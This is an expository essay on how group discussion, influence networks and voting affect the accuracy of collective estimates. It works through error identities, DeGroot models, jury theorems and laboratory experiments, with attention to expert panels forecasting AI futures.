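# When group discussion improves or degrades collective estimates, and what that means for expert panels on AI futures

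## What it means for discussion to improve an estimate

When several people must settle on one number, such as next year's inflation rate or the probability of an accident, they can average their separate answers or talk first. Committees, juries and expert panels usually talk. Researchers have studied for about a century whether talking helps, and they have found that some groups end up closer to the truth than the average of their members' separate answers, while others end up further away. This matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because nobody can measure the technology's future in advance, and people who need estimates of it often turn to panels of experts who disagree.

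An independent estimate is an answer that a person gives before seeing or hearing anyone else's. In a nominal group, the members never meet, and a researcher combines their independent estimates using a formula. In an interacting group, the members discuss the question before they answer, jointly or individually. Any comparison of the two kinds of group has to start with what averaging achieves without discussion.

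### Galton's ox and the limits of averaging

The best-known nominal group comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, England, where visitors paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh after it was slaughtered and dressed. The closest guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the entry cards, discarded 13 that were defective or illegible, and published an analysis of the other 787 in 1907. His printed figures contain small errors, which *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) corrected from his worksheets. The dressed ox weighed 1,197 pounds. The median (middle) guess was 1,208 pounds, and the mean was exactly 1,197 pounds. The standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the guesses were, was about 62 pounds.

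The mean did so much better than the visitors because some guessed too high and others too low, and these errors offset each other in an average. If people guess independently, and their guesses centre on the truth, the typical error of the mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. For Galton's crowd, that is 62 divided by 28, or roughly 2 pounds, so getting the weight exactly right took a little luck, though not much. It also took a crowd that knew something about cattle. Many of the entrants were butchers and farmers, and soon after Galton's article appeared, a critic objected that he had measured the voice of the experts rather than the people, as Reia and Fontanari (2020) recount in *Wisdom of crowds*.

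The condition that guesses centre on the truth often fails. A shared bias is an error that most members make in the same direction, and averaging does not remove it, however many people guess. Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* gives two examples from a public event in Buenos Aires. The audience's average guess for the height of the Eiffel Tower was 344.4 metres, close to the true 324, but their average guess for the number of Roman emperors was 19.5, far below the true 134. Stafford attributes the underestimate to people counting the emperors they could remember, which everyone does in much the same way.

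Suppose each member's answer falls 10 units short of the truth on average, and the answers vary independently with a variance of 900. The expected squared error of the group's average is then 100 + 900/n, where n is the number of members. It is 200 with nine members and 101 with nine hundred, and it stays above 100 however large the group is.

People can introduce a bias of this kind by accident. Sunstein (2005), in *Group Judgments*, imagines an experimenter who remarks, before people guess how many jelly beans are in a jar of 800, that many such jars hold 500. Most guesses would then be too low. He also describes a small poll of his law school colleagues on the weight of a space shuttle's fuel, which is four million pounds. Their median answer was 200,000 pounds, while one enormous guess raised their mean to almost 56 million. When hardly anyone in a group knows anything about the question,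 choosing between the median and the mean does not make the group's estimate accurate.

### The error identity

An exact equation connects the accuracy of a group's average with the accuracy of its members. Group error is the squared distance between the group's average estimate and the truth. Individual error is the average, over members, of each member's squared distance from the truth. Then, for any set of estimates whatever:

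individual error = group error + variance of the estimates

The proof splits each member's error into the difference between the member's estimate and the group's mean, plus the difference between that mean and the truth. When this sum is squared and averaged over the members, the cross term vanishes because differences from a mean add up to zero, leaving only the two squared terms.

Five people estimate 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 when the true value is 60. Their mean is 40, which misses by 20, so the group error is 20 squared, or 400. Their distances from the mean are 30, 20, 10, 0 and 60, and the squares of these average 1,000, which is the variance. Their distances from the truth are 50, 40, 30, 20 and 40, and the squares of these average 1,400. This is the individual error, and it equals the group error plus the variance.

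Since a variance cannot be negative, the group error can never exceed the individual error. Reia and Fontanari warn against seeking out disagreement just to subtract a larger variance, because the variance and the individual error do not move independently, and answers that are more spread out may also be worse. Reia and Fontanari checked this with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists predict the American economy every quarter for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. For forecasts of the current quarter's gross domestic product (GDP), rounds with more disagreement tended to have larger group errors, with a correlation of 0.31. For forecasts a year ahead, the correlation was 0.14.

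### Better than what?

The same five people now talk and answer again. Their second answers, below, are invented but plausible.

| Member | Before discussion | Distance from 60 | After discussion | Distance from 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 20 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 35 | 25 |
| D | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| E | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Mean estimate | 40 | 20 | 35 | 25 |

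Four members have moved closer to the truth and the fifth has not moved, yet the mean is now further from it. E's overestimate had been offsetting the others' low answers, and nothing offset them once E gave it up. Group error has risen from 400 to 625, while individual error has fallen from 1,400 to 645.

Both changes follow from applying the identity before and after the discussion and subtracting. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (Pilgrim and Becker, 2024) shows that the change in individual error equals the change in group error plus the change in variance. Here that is 225 − 980 = −755. Discussion usually draws people's estimates together (variance fell in 90% of the 2,236 experimental trials the paper reanalysed), and whenever it does, individual error improves more, or worsens less, than group error. From the same table, one researcher could truthfully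 report that discussion made people more accurate, and another that it made their average less accurate. *How social information can improve estimation accuracy in human groups* (Jayles, Kim and colleagues, 2017) traces part of the long dispute over social influence to this choice of measure.

The better measure depends on how the answers will be used. Group error matters when a panel publishes a single figure, but if the members return to their own ministries and laboratories and each act on their own opinion, the measure to use is individual error.

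Studies also differ in what they compare the discussing group with. Only a comparison with the average of the members' independent estimates isolates the effect of talking, and only if the study also includes people who revise their answers alone, since a second attempt may change an answer without any discussion. The five people in the table did worse by this standard.

Comparison with the typical member is a much easier test. The group's 35 misses by 25, which beats the members' first answers, which missed by 36 on average. But the plain average of those answers, 40, missed by only 20 before any discussion. The test is easier still for a median. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) points out that if the truth lies above the median, the median is closer to it than every estimate below the median, which is half of them. A median therefore does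 at least as well as half the group on any question, even when every member is far from the truth.

A mean lacks even that assurance, because the identity concerns the average of squared errors, which a few wild answers can inflate. In one round of the economists' survey, four outliers pulled the mean so far off that 85% of the 39 forecasters did better than it. Reia and Fontanari found that, across 8,650 sets of forecasts, the mean beat most of the forecasters in 66.8% of sets and all of them in 1.7%.

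The last figure concerns comparison with the best member, which is the hardest standard to meet and the hardest to interpret. Somebody in every group turns out to have been closest, partly by luck. When Reia and Fontanari replaced the economists with simulated forecasters who had no bias, the mean still beat every one of them only 16.3% of the time. Failing to match the best member after the fact is therefore weak evidence against a group. A panel's organiser needs to know whether anyone could have identified that member beforehand. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) treats this as a choice between relying on the most accurate panellist and averaging all the panellists' estimates, and reports that people are reluctant to average and would rather find an expert.

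In a much-quoted summary of the older literature, Sunstein draws on reviews by the psychologists Daniel Gigone and Reid Hastie to conclude that discussing groups do about as well as their average member or slightly better, and worse than their best member. This finding can support either optimism or pessimism about discussion, depending on the baseline. It leaves open whether the groups did better than a formula would have done using the same people's independent estimates.

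### Kinds of question

When one member can prove the answer to the rest, discussion can correct the group's errors in a way that no formula for combining their estimates can. If four people have an algebra problem wrong and the fifth has it right, averaging their answers is useless, but the fifth can go through the steps and the others will see the answer is right. Such an answer is called demonstrable. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin contrasted problems of this kind with matters of judgment, such as a jury's verdict, where success means reaching agreement. Levine and Smith (2013), in *Group Cognition*, describe the difference as a continuum and list conditions that Laughlin and a colleague set for the demonstrable end. These include that the group agrees on the system of reasoning that yields the answer, that it has enough information to work the answer out, and that at least one member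 knows the answer.

A question can have a true answer that nobody in the discussion can demonstrate. The ox had an exact weight, but nobody at the show could have proved it to a sceptical farmer. When proof isn't available, people have to go by other signs, such as how many agree, who sounds sure and who has the reputation. Collins, in *Group deliberation*, classes forecasting as a judgment task because there is no correct answer to point to when the forecasters make their estimates. That seems right for the forecast as a whole but perhaps too strong for its parts, since an argument about the future usually contains some claims that a member can settle on the spot. For example, a panellist can show a colleague that he has misread a chart or counted the same cost twice.

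How estimates can be combined also depends on the form of the answer. Numbers allow a compromise, and a mean makes sense if the scale is not arbitrary. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, give the example of earthquake severity. If it could equally well be measured on a linear or a logarithmic scale, the average of several experts' estimates would depend on which scale they used. Grades and phrases like "very unlikely" can be ranked but not averaged, so combining them requires a median or something similar.

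A yes-or-no question has no compromise answer, so groups usually combine their members' answers by majority vote. In his jury theorem, the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet showed that if each voter is independently more likely than not to be right, the majority becomes nearly certain to be right as the group grows. Three independent voters who are each right 67% of the time produce a correct majority about 74% of the time. But if each is right only 33% of the time, the majority is right about 26% of the time. In this yes-or-no counterpart of shared bias, adding voters makes the majority even less likely to be right.

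The error identity also holds exactly for probability forecasts if we score the truth as 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies it to averaged forecasts. If three people put the chance of an event at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and the event occurs, the group error is 0.25, which is the average individual error of 0.31 minus the variance of 0.06. A single result is hard to interpret, because a forecast of 30% is not refuted when the event happens. Establishing calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, takes many forecasts.

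A panel can also contradict itself on linked questions even when each member's estimates are consistent. Dietrich and List describe three economists who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP. Each economist's first two figures multiply to give the third. But multiplying the panel's medians for the first two gives a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, while its median for GDP itself is 2,900 billion. The means do not multiply correctly either. The same can happen to a panel that estimates when some technology will arrive and, separately, what will follow if it does.

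### What is unusual about questions on AI futures

Suppose a panel estimates the year in which AI systems will be able to do most paid work, or the probability that such systems will cause a catastrophe before 2100. Both are judgment questions in the sense above, and they are also awkward for several other reasons.

Group error and individual error can be calculated only once the true value is known, which may take decades. Some questions will never resolve because they are conditional on a policy that no government will adopt. The variance of the panel's answers can be measured immediately, so organisers can see the members converge, as the five people in the table did, but they can't tell whether the average has moved towards the truth. Forecasts also become less accurate as the time horizon grows, even over short spans. In the economists' survey, forecasts for the current quarter were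 about three times as accurate as forecasts for a year ahead.

Some of the events are rare or have no precedent. Weather forecasters make enough predictions to learn how often it rains when they say 30%, and Steyvers and Miller (2014) note that anyone who tracks an expert's judgments over time can estimate and correct the systematic bias in them. Neither is possible for an event that has never happened.

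The relevant evidence is also spread across several fields. A machine-learning researcher may know how fast the systems are improving, an economist how slowly firms adopt new tools, and a security specialist how attackers behave. None of them can easily check the others' claims, so the rest of the panel may have to take an answer on trust even if it is demonstrable within one field. This spread of evidence is also the strongest reason to let them talk, since averaging their independent estimates combines their conclusions without any of them learning the others' facts.

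Finally, the experts may share a bias. Sunstein observes that people who have similar training or work closely together are likely to see things the same way, and both are often true of AI researchers. The size and direction of any such bias are hard to establish before the outcomes are known. The economists learn the result of every forecast within about a year, yet when Reia and Fontanari tested whether unbiased scatter could explain the errors of the economists' averages, they rejected that explanation at the 5% level in 85% of cases.

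## Mathematical models of what discussion does to a group's average

The earlier table of five people used invented second answers. A mathematical model calculates second answers from a rule for how people revise their estimates, so we can work out when a group's average should improve and when it should get worse.

### The DeGroot model

The standard rule comes from the American statistician Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974. Every member starts with an independent estimate. In each round, all members replace their estimates with a weighted average of everyone's current estimates, including their own. Each member's weights add up to 1 and stay the same from round to round. A member may weight everyone equally, copy one colleague, ignore another, or keep their own estimate almost unchanged.

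An average of averages is still an average, so after any number of rounds each estimate is a weighted average of the estimates the members began with. Usually the members end up agreeing on a single number:

final estimate = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + ... + vₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the initial estimates and v₁ to vₙ are the influence weights, which add up to 1. An influence weight is how much one member's initial estimate counts in the group's final estimate. It depends on how closely the others listen to that member and on how much influence those listeners have. The group may not reach agreement if it splits into parts that never listen to each other. It also fails to agree if member A listens only to B and C while B and C listen only to A, because the two sides then swap estimates forever.

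People can gain influence just by refusing to change their estimates. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020) point out in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* that the others revise in response to a stubborn member, who doesn't revise in return. Suppose the five people from the earlier example, where the true value is 60, all move towards the group's current average in every round, B by 20% of the distance and the others by 80%.

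| Member | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 34 | 36.9 | 36.2 | 32.5 |
| B | 20 | 24 | 26.7 | 28.6 | 32.5 |
| C | 30 | 38 | 37.7 | 36.3 | 32.5 |
| D | 40 | 40 | 38.1 | 36.4 | 32.5 |
| E | 100 | 52 | 40.5 | 36.9 | 32.5 |
| Mean | 40 | 37.6 | 36.0 | 34.9 | 32.5 |

When people revise in this way, each person's influence is inversely proportional to the fraction of the distance they move. B's fraction is a quarter of everyone else's, so B has four times the influence of each other member, or half the total. Half of B's estimate of 20 plus an eighth of each of the other estimates is 32.5.

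If all five moved at the same rate, they would have equal influence and converge on 40. The next table shows where they end up if one of them has half the influence and the other four share the rest equally. Once everybody agrees, the variance is zero, so group error and individual error are equal.

| Member with half the influence | Final estimate | Final error, group and individual |
|---|---|---|
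| Nobody (equal influence) | 40 | 400 |
| A | 28.75 | 977 |
| B | 32.5 | 756 |
| C | 36.25 | 564 |
| D | 40 | 400 |
| E | 62.5 | 6 |

Before the discussion, group error was 400 and individual error was 1,400. Group error rises if A, B or C dominates, but individual error falls in every row. To make the members worse on average, the group would have to agree on a number more than 37 away from the truth, such as A's answer of 10.

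### Which way the average moves

The size of the shift follows from an exact formula that Pilgrim and Becker derive from the DeGroot model:

shift of the mean = spread of the first estimates × inequality of influence × correlation between influence and estimates

The spread is the standard deviation of the estimates, 31.6 for the five people. Inequality of influence is the standard deviation of the influence weights divided by their mean, which is 0.75 when one of the five has half the influence. If that person is B, the correlation between influence and estimates is −0.32, and the mean drops by 7.5. If it is E, the correlation is 0.95, and the mean rises by 22.5. The mean doesn't change if everyone has equal influence or if influence is uncorrelated with the estimates.

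The formula gives the direction of the shift, up or down, but whether that is an improvement depends on where the truth lies. Pilgrim and Becker therefore split the shift into two parts. One is the accuracy-influence correlation, which is positive when the more accurate members have more influence. The other measures whether members close to the group's average have more influence, and they call it herding. An equivalent way to write their result is:

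final bias ÷ initial bias = 1 + (S − T) ÷ (2 × initial group error)

Bias here means the group's mean minus the truth. S is the average of the members' squared errors weighted by influence, minus the unweighted average. It is negative when accurate members have more influence. T is the same calculation for the members' squared distances from the group's mean, and it is negative when members near the mean have more influence. A ratio of 1 means that the group's mean has not moved, and a ratio of 0 means that it now equals the truth. Above 1, the mean has moved away from the truth. Below −1, it has passed the truth and ended up further away than it started, on the other side.

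B and E both miss the truth by 40, so S is 75 whichever of them dominates. But B's estimate is close to the group's average and E's is far from it. If B dominates, T is −225, the ratio is 1 + 300/800 = 1.375, and the group's error grows from 20 to 27.5. If E dominates, T is 975, the ratio is −0.125, and the error shrinks to 2.5. Accurate members improve the average only to the extent that they disagree with it. D is the most accurate of the five, but D's estimate happens to equal the group's average, so S and T are both −375 and D's dominance leaves the average unchanged.

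A strong correlation between members' accuracy and their influence usually helps, but it can be too strong. The most accurate member of a group is often less accurate than the group's average estimate, so giving that person nearly all the influence loses the benefit of averaging.

Pilgrim and Becker reanalysed 2,236 trials from six published experiments. In each trial, one group answered one question. In three experiments people saw only one another's numbers, in two they typed messages, and in one they talked face to face. The variance of the estimates rose in 9% of trials and fell in 90%, and where it fell, it dropped by about 64% on average. The data fit the equation linking individual error, group error and variance almost perfectly, but this isn't evidence for the DeGroot model, because the equation is an arithmetic identity that holds however people revise their estimates.

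After open discussion, or an exchange of numerical estimates in which everyone was equally visible, individuals who changed their answers were more likely to improve than to get worse, even when their group's average had got worse. The exception was groups organised around one central member. When the average of such a group got worse, members who changed their answers were no more likely to improve than to get worse, and no more likely to improve than people who had revised alone.

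People with the best records on other questions also benefited from communication, and Pilgrim and Becker found no sign that the benefit depended on skill. However, they sorted people only into quarters, and a real specialist may outperform a group by much more than the top quarter of participants did in these experiments. They also could not measure individual influence in these data, so the reanalysis does not test their account of accuracy and herding.

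### How much influence an accurate member should have

Tian, Wang and Bullo (2022), in *How Social Influence Affects the Wisdom of Crowds in Influence Networks*, work out how best to distribute influence among members whose first estimates are independent and centre on the truth but differ in reliability. The group's final estimate then also centres on the truth, and its expected squared error is the sum of each member's variance multiplied by the square of that member's influence weight.

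If three people's estimates have variances of 100, 200 and 300 and each person has equal influence, the expected squared error of the group's average is 600/9, or about 67. The best weights are inversely proportional to the variances, at roughly 55%, 27% and 18%, and they reduce the error to about 55. If the most reliable person has 80% of the influence and the others have 10% each, the error is 69, slightly worse than with equal influence. Tian and colleagues prove more generally that unequal influence improves the average if the more accurate members have more of it, but not too much more, and makes it worse if the less accurate members have more. If everyone is equally reliable, any inequality in influence makes the average worse.

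*Wisdom of Crowds Effects* extends this way of thinking to members whose errors are correlated.

The formula in *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025) accounts for how large members' mistakes are and how much members tend to make the same ones. But redistributing influence can't remove a bias that all members share, because their weights add up to 1.

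Pilgrim and Becker show that specialists can always lower their expected squared error by giving the group's average some weight, provided that their errors are independent of the group's and neither is biased. If a specialist's variance is 100 and that of the group's average is 400, the best mixture is 80% the specialist's own view and 20% the group's, which lowers the variance to 80. Listening to the group raises the variance above 100 only if the specialist gives their own view less than 60% of the weight. But specialists have to know roughly how accurate they are to choose the mixture.

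### A dominant speaker and the true side of the mean

Often nobody knows which members are accurate. Becker and colleagues derive a rule for this case by supposing that one member dominates and the rest have equal influence. If there are N members whose first estimates have the mean M, and the dominant member has estimate H and influence weight C, then

shift of the mean = (C − 1/N) × N/(N − 1) × (H − M)

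A dominant member has more than an equal share of influence, so C is larger than 1/N and the mean always moves towards H. The group therefore moves towards the truth if the dominant member's estimate is on the same side of the mean as the truth, and away from it otherwise. For E, the shift is 0.3 × 1.25 × 60, or 22.5, as before.

Suppose that a person's chance of dominating does not depend on their estimate. The dominant member is then in effect a random draw from the group, so the chance that the average moves in the right direction is the proportion of members whose first estimates are on the same side of the mean as the true value. When this proportion is above one half, discussion should improve the average more often than not. Of the five people, only E is on that side, so the proportion is 0.2. The average improves if E dominates, gets worse if A, B or C does, and does not change if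 D does.

The assumption that domination is random has some support. Becker and colleagues counted the messages people sent in online discussions and found almost no correlation between talkativeness and accuracy (−0.01 in one dataset and 0.05 in another). Their experiments also broadly support the rule itself.

Discussion can move a group's average in the right direction but too far. As E's influence rises from 20%, the group's estimate climbs from 40 past the true value of 60. At about 73% influence, the estimate reaches 80, which is as far above the truth as 40 was below it, and any more influence makes it less accurate than it was before the discussion. In general, a move toward the truth improves the average only if it is less than twice the average's original distance from the truth. Becker and colleagues assume that overshooting is rare because, in experiments, even a central member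 shifts the others only a little. That assumption seems safer for strangers in a chat room than for a committee with a highly respected chair.

The rule also concerns how often the average improves, not by how much. If each of the five is equally likely to dominate, the final group errors in the table average 541, compared with 400 before the discussion. The same happens whatever proportion of the group is on the true side, because a randomly chosen dominant speaker moves the mean up as much as down on average, and this scatter adds to the expected squared error. An organiser who worries most about large mistakes should therefore be wary of a dominant speaker even where the rule favours discussion.

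The distribution of first estimates can matter even if nobody dominates the discussion. Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012), in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, simulated 100 people whose opinions drifted towards the group's mean and back towards their own first answers. Most of the first answers were low and a few were very high. The ordinary mean hardly moved, but the geometric mean, which is less sensitive to a few huge guesses, rose as the many low guessers moved up. Social influence therefore helped, and sticking to first answers hurt, if the truth was well above the initial geometric mean, while the reverse held if the truth was below it. Mavrodiev and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether social influence is good or bad for a group without saying where the group starts.

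When a question is unresolved, nobody knows whether the group's initial mean is too high or too low. Suppose ten experts estimate the year in which AI systems will be able to do most paid work, and three very late answers pull the mean above the other seven. The proportion of experts on the same side of the mean as the truth is 0.7 if the true date is earlier than the mean and 0.3 if it is later. The organiser can calculate both figures but cannot tell which applies. An organiser who knew would not need the rule, because they could move the panel's estimate towards the true date.

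### Votes and juries

The same discussion can make a group's average more accurate and its majority vote wrong, according to *The Crowd Classification Problem* (2021). Suppose the true value in the example were 20 instead of 60, and the five people voted on whether it was below 35. Before discussion, A, B and C would correctly vote yes. If discussion brought everyone to 37, the mean would be closer to the truth than the original 40, but all five would vote no.

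Models of voting usually start from Condorcet's jury theorem. According to the theorem, the majority of a large jury is almost certain to be right if members vote independently and each is right more than half the time. The size needed depends heavily on how often each member is right. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, for the majority to be right more than 80% of the time, a jury needs 17 members if each is right 60% of the time, 71 if each is right 55%, and 1,771 if each is right 51%.

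Real voters are rarely independent, even if they never meet and vote in secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the example of jurors who hear the same witnesses. If a witness lies convincingly, most of the jurors will be wrong, and adding jurors will not help. In a more realistic version of the theorem, the majority's reliability still grows with the size of the jury, but only up to roughly the probability that the shared evidence points to the right verdict.

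Discussion makes jurors' evidence more alike, which weakens independence, but it also gives each juror more evidence. *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2022) models both effects using a fixed set of sources, which may be facts, arguments or perspectives. Each juror initially knows some of the sources, shares each with a certain probability, and absorbs what others share with a certain probability. Jurors then add up the strength of their evidence and vote accordingly.

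Discussion cannot make the majority more reliable than a single person who knew every source. With five sources of the quality that Dietrich and Spiekermann assume, that person would be right about 87% of the time. Without discussion, their theorem guarantees that a large group approaches this limit only if each member has more than an 87% chance of knowing each source beforehand. If members discuss and absorb 85% of the sources that others share, a 20% chance is enough.

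Their simulations, mostly of nine people and five sources, also turned up five kinds of case in which discussion makes the majority less reliable:

- each member starts with a single source that nobody else has
- members share very little
- members share some sources much more readily than others
- members absorb some sources much more readily than others
- one member does nearly all the sharing

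In each case, a few pieces of evidence reach almost everyone and outweigh the rest. The case where each person has one private source matches Condorcet's assumption of independent voters. Each piece of evidence affects exactly one vote before the discussion, but partial sharing makes some pieces affect more votes than others.

Dietrich and Spiekermann conjecture that discussion will help in any plausible situation if members share a lot and treat all sources alike. They do not think everyone has to contribute equally, whereas Becker and colleagues recommend equal participation as a safeguard against dominant speakers. They disagree because their models differ in what members exchange. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's model members share evidence, so a talkative member can help by passing on everyone's. In Becker and colleagues' model members respond to each other's estimates, so the danger is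 that a talkative member merely pulls the others towards a number.

### Jurors who speak up only when they disagree

In another jury theorem, much depends on who reveals which evidence. *You All Need to Hear This* (Bauer and Haret, 2026) models a jury choosing between two options. There is a fixed set of equally weighted items of evidence, and the better option is defined as the one that more items favour. Each juror draws the same number of items at random and votes for the option that more of those items favour. Jurors who disagree with the majority then reveal all the items they hold for their own side. Everyone accepts the new evidence and votes again, until the jury is unanimous or the dissenters have nothing left to reveal.

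In one of their examples, five items of evidence favour the better option and four favour the worse one. Three jurors hold three items each, and two initially vote for the better option. The dissenter then reveals two items that the others had not seen. The other two change their minds, and the jury unanimously picks the worse option. Because nobody now disagrees, the jurors never share the remaining evidence for the better option.

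The theorem describes what happens as the jury becomes very large. The table applies it to 100 items, 60 of which favour the better option. Each juror draws an odd number of items so that nobody starts undecided.

| Items each juror draws | First vote | After one round | Final vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 or fewer | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 41 to 63 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 69 or more | Right | Right | Right |

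In a large jury, the dissenters after the first vote together hold all 40 items of evidence for the worse option, and they reveal every one. If each juror drew 39 items or fewer, none has enough evidence for the better option to outweigh those 40, and the whole jury switches to the worse option. If each drew between 41 and 63, a few jurors hold out for the better option. As the new dissenters, they reveal all 60 items on their side and win everyone back. This jury would reach the wrong answer if discussion stopped after one round. If each drew 65 or 67, ties make the outcome uncertain.

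Discussion therefore leads the jury to the better option only if each juror starts with more items of evidence than the total number that favour the worse option. Bauer and Haret concede that the range in which discussion fails may be the more realistic one. Their result is pessimistic partly because only dissenters speak in the model. If the majority also revealed its evidence, a large jury would see all 100 items in the first round and choose correctly.

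The outcome also depends on which evidence jurors are likely to find at the start. Bauer and Haret ran simulations that varied how easy each side's evidence was to find. With few items per juror and both sides equally easy to find, the final vote was almost always wrong. It was much more often right when evidence for the better option was somewhat harder to find, because supporters of that option then began as a minority and so were the ones who spoke up. But if that evidence was too hard to find, the better option had no supporters to speak for it.

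### What the models leave out

In the DeGroot model, people respond only to each other's numbers, not to the reasons behind them, so the final estimate must lie between the lowest and highest initial estimates. If all five people had started below 60, no set of weights could have brought them to the true value. In a real meeting, one of them might notice that everyone had forgotten a major cost, and the group might then move above its highest initial estimate. The model also fixes the weights in advance, whereas a real speaker can lose influence partway through by making an obvious mistake.

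The jury models include reasons, but mostly as items to count or add up. Bauer and Haret acknowledge that their jurors cannot reject evidence or withhold it tactically. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a more general version of their model that allows for biased sharing and for arguments that are convincing only in combination, but it does not explain why people share what they do.

People may have reason to vote against their own beliefs even when everyone wants the right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a juror, one of nine, who believes the defendant is guilty. She reasons that her vote matters only if the other eight are split evenly, and that in that case four competent colleagues must have seen signs of innocence, so she votes to acquit. If all nine reasoned this way, they would acquit a defendant they all believed guilty. Most people probably don't vote this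 way, if only because they care about voting sincerely. Members of an expert panel may have more ordinary reasons to give estimates they don't believe, such as loyalty to an employer or reluctance to contradict a friend.

These models represent rank only through its effects, as a larger influence weight or a greater chance that others will absorb what someone shares. They do not explain why a chair or a famous professor has that influence, or predict how much they have. Becker and colleagues measured only talkativeness, among anonymous strangers, and suspect that status and group norms have stronger effects in real organisations.

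## Laboratory experiments on numerical estimates

In most experiments relevant to these models, people estimate a quantity alone, learn something about other people's answers, and estimate again. The researchers know the true value, so they can measure how accurate the group and its members were before and after. In some experiments people see only each other's numbers, which is close to what the DeGroot model assumes. In others they talk, so they can also share facts and arguments.

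### Seeing only other people's numbers

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the length of the border with Italy and the number of murders in 2006. They answered each question five times in a row. Between attempts, they saw no information about the others' answers for two of the questions, the group's mean for another two, and everybody's answers for the remaining two. Students were paid only for accuracy, not for agreeing with the others. They earned 1.40 Swiss francs for an estimate within 10% of the truth, less for one within 40%, and nothing for anything worse.

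A few enormous guesses pulled the ordinary mean far above the true value. When students first estimated Switzerland's population density, which was 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, the mean of their guesses was 2,644 and the geometric mean was 132. Lorenz and colleagues therefore measured accuracy on a logarithmic scale, where the geometric mean replaces the ordinary one.

When the students could see each other's answers, the variance of their estimates fell sharply, but the group's error did not fall significantly. Variance and error both changed little when the answers were hidden. The students also rated their certainty after the first and fifth attempts, and it rose more among those who had seen other people's answers, although their groups had not become significantly more accurate. Lorenz and colleagues worry that a government consulting such a group would see a narrow range of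 answers from confident people, while the truth might lie near the edge of that range or outside it.

Group error fell slightly, especially when the students saw the mean. Lorenz and colleagues attributed this to their use of the arithmetic mean, which they had chosen because most people understand it. That mean was far too high, so it pulled up answers that had mostly been too low.

Even the first estimates may not have been fully independent. They seemed to vary less when the students knew that others would see them, mainly on the crime questions. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that people felt uneasy about standing out. This effect could be stronger when an organiser collects first estimates and then reads them aloud with names attached.

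Later researchers disputed that influence had done any harm. By the error identity, if the variance falls and group error stays the same, individual error must fall by the same amount as the variance. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) reports that Farrell reanalysed the Zurich data in 2011 and confirmed that individual students had become more accurate. Becker also argues from simulations that the experiment was too small to detect a modest improvement in the group's accuracy.

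A similar objection applies to the measure Lorenz and colleagues used for the position of the truth among the estimates. It counts the estimates on each side of the truth and takes the smaller count, so the best score for 12 people is 6. Seeing other people's answers lowered the score by about 1. But the score can fall even when nobody becomes less accurate. Among the five people in the first table, it falls from 1 to 0 after discussion because all five end up below the true value of 60, yet none of them is further from it than before. The lower score matters to a reader who treats the group's range as a margin of error, but much less to the members themselves.

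### Equal and centralized networks

Becker's dissertation also describes a larger experiment, which he published with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola in 2017. They recruited 1,360 people online and placed 1,040 of them in 26 networks of 40. In half of the networks everyone had the same number of contacts, while in the other half one randomly chosen person had far more than anyone else. Participants looked at pictures and estimated, for example, the number of sweets in a jar or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Those in networks then saw their contacts' average answer and revised their own, twice. The remaining 320 revised their answers alone.

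In the equal networks, the spread of the estimates fell by 43%, much as it did in Zurich. The average error of individual estimates fell by 23%, and the error of the group's mean fell by 10%. People who revised alone improved by only 3%, and their groups' means did not become significantly more accurate, so having a second attempt does not explain the improvement in the networks.

The group's mean improved because the people who started closest to the truth revised least, which gave them more influence. The correlation between a person's initial error and the size of their revision was 0.41. Some of this correlation arose because inaccurate people were further from their contacts' average and so had more room to revise, but it was still 0.25 after Becker allowed for that. Groups with a stronger correlation improved more.

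In the centralized networks, the error of the mean fell by 43% when the central person's first estimate was on the same side of the group's mean as the truth, and rose by 19% when it was on the other side. The central people had no special knowledge and no chance to argue. They affected the result because more people saw their numbers.

The improvement in the equal networks was consistent but small, with the typical error of the mean falling from 0.69 to 0.62 standard deviations of the first estimates. Individual estimates usually improve more than the mean does, and they improve quickly. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* (Vande Kerckhove et al., 2016) reports on groups of six who guessed proportions on a scale of 0 to 100. The median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after people first saw each other's answers, and only to 9.8 after a second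 exchange.

Jayles and colleagues controlled how good the information was by secretly planting correct answers. Their participants, in France and Japan, answered one after another. Each gave an estimate, saw either the previous answer or the geometric mean of the previous three, and then gave a final estimate. Virtual experts, artificial participants who always gave the true value, made up 0%, 20%, 43% or 80% of a sequence. The questions were hard enough for answers to differ by factors of thousands.

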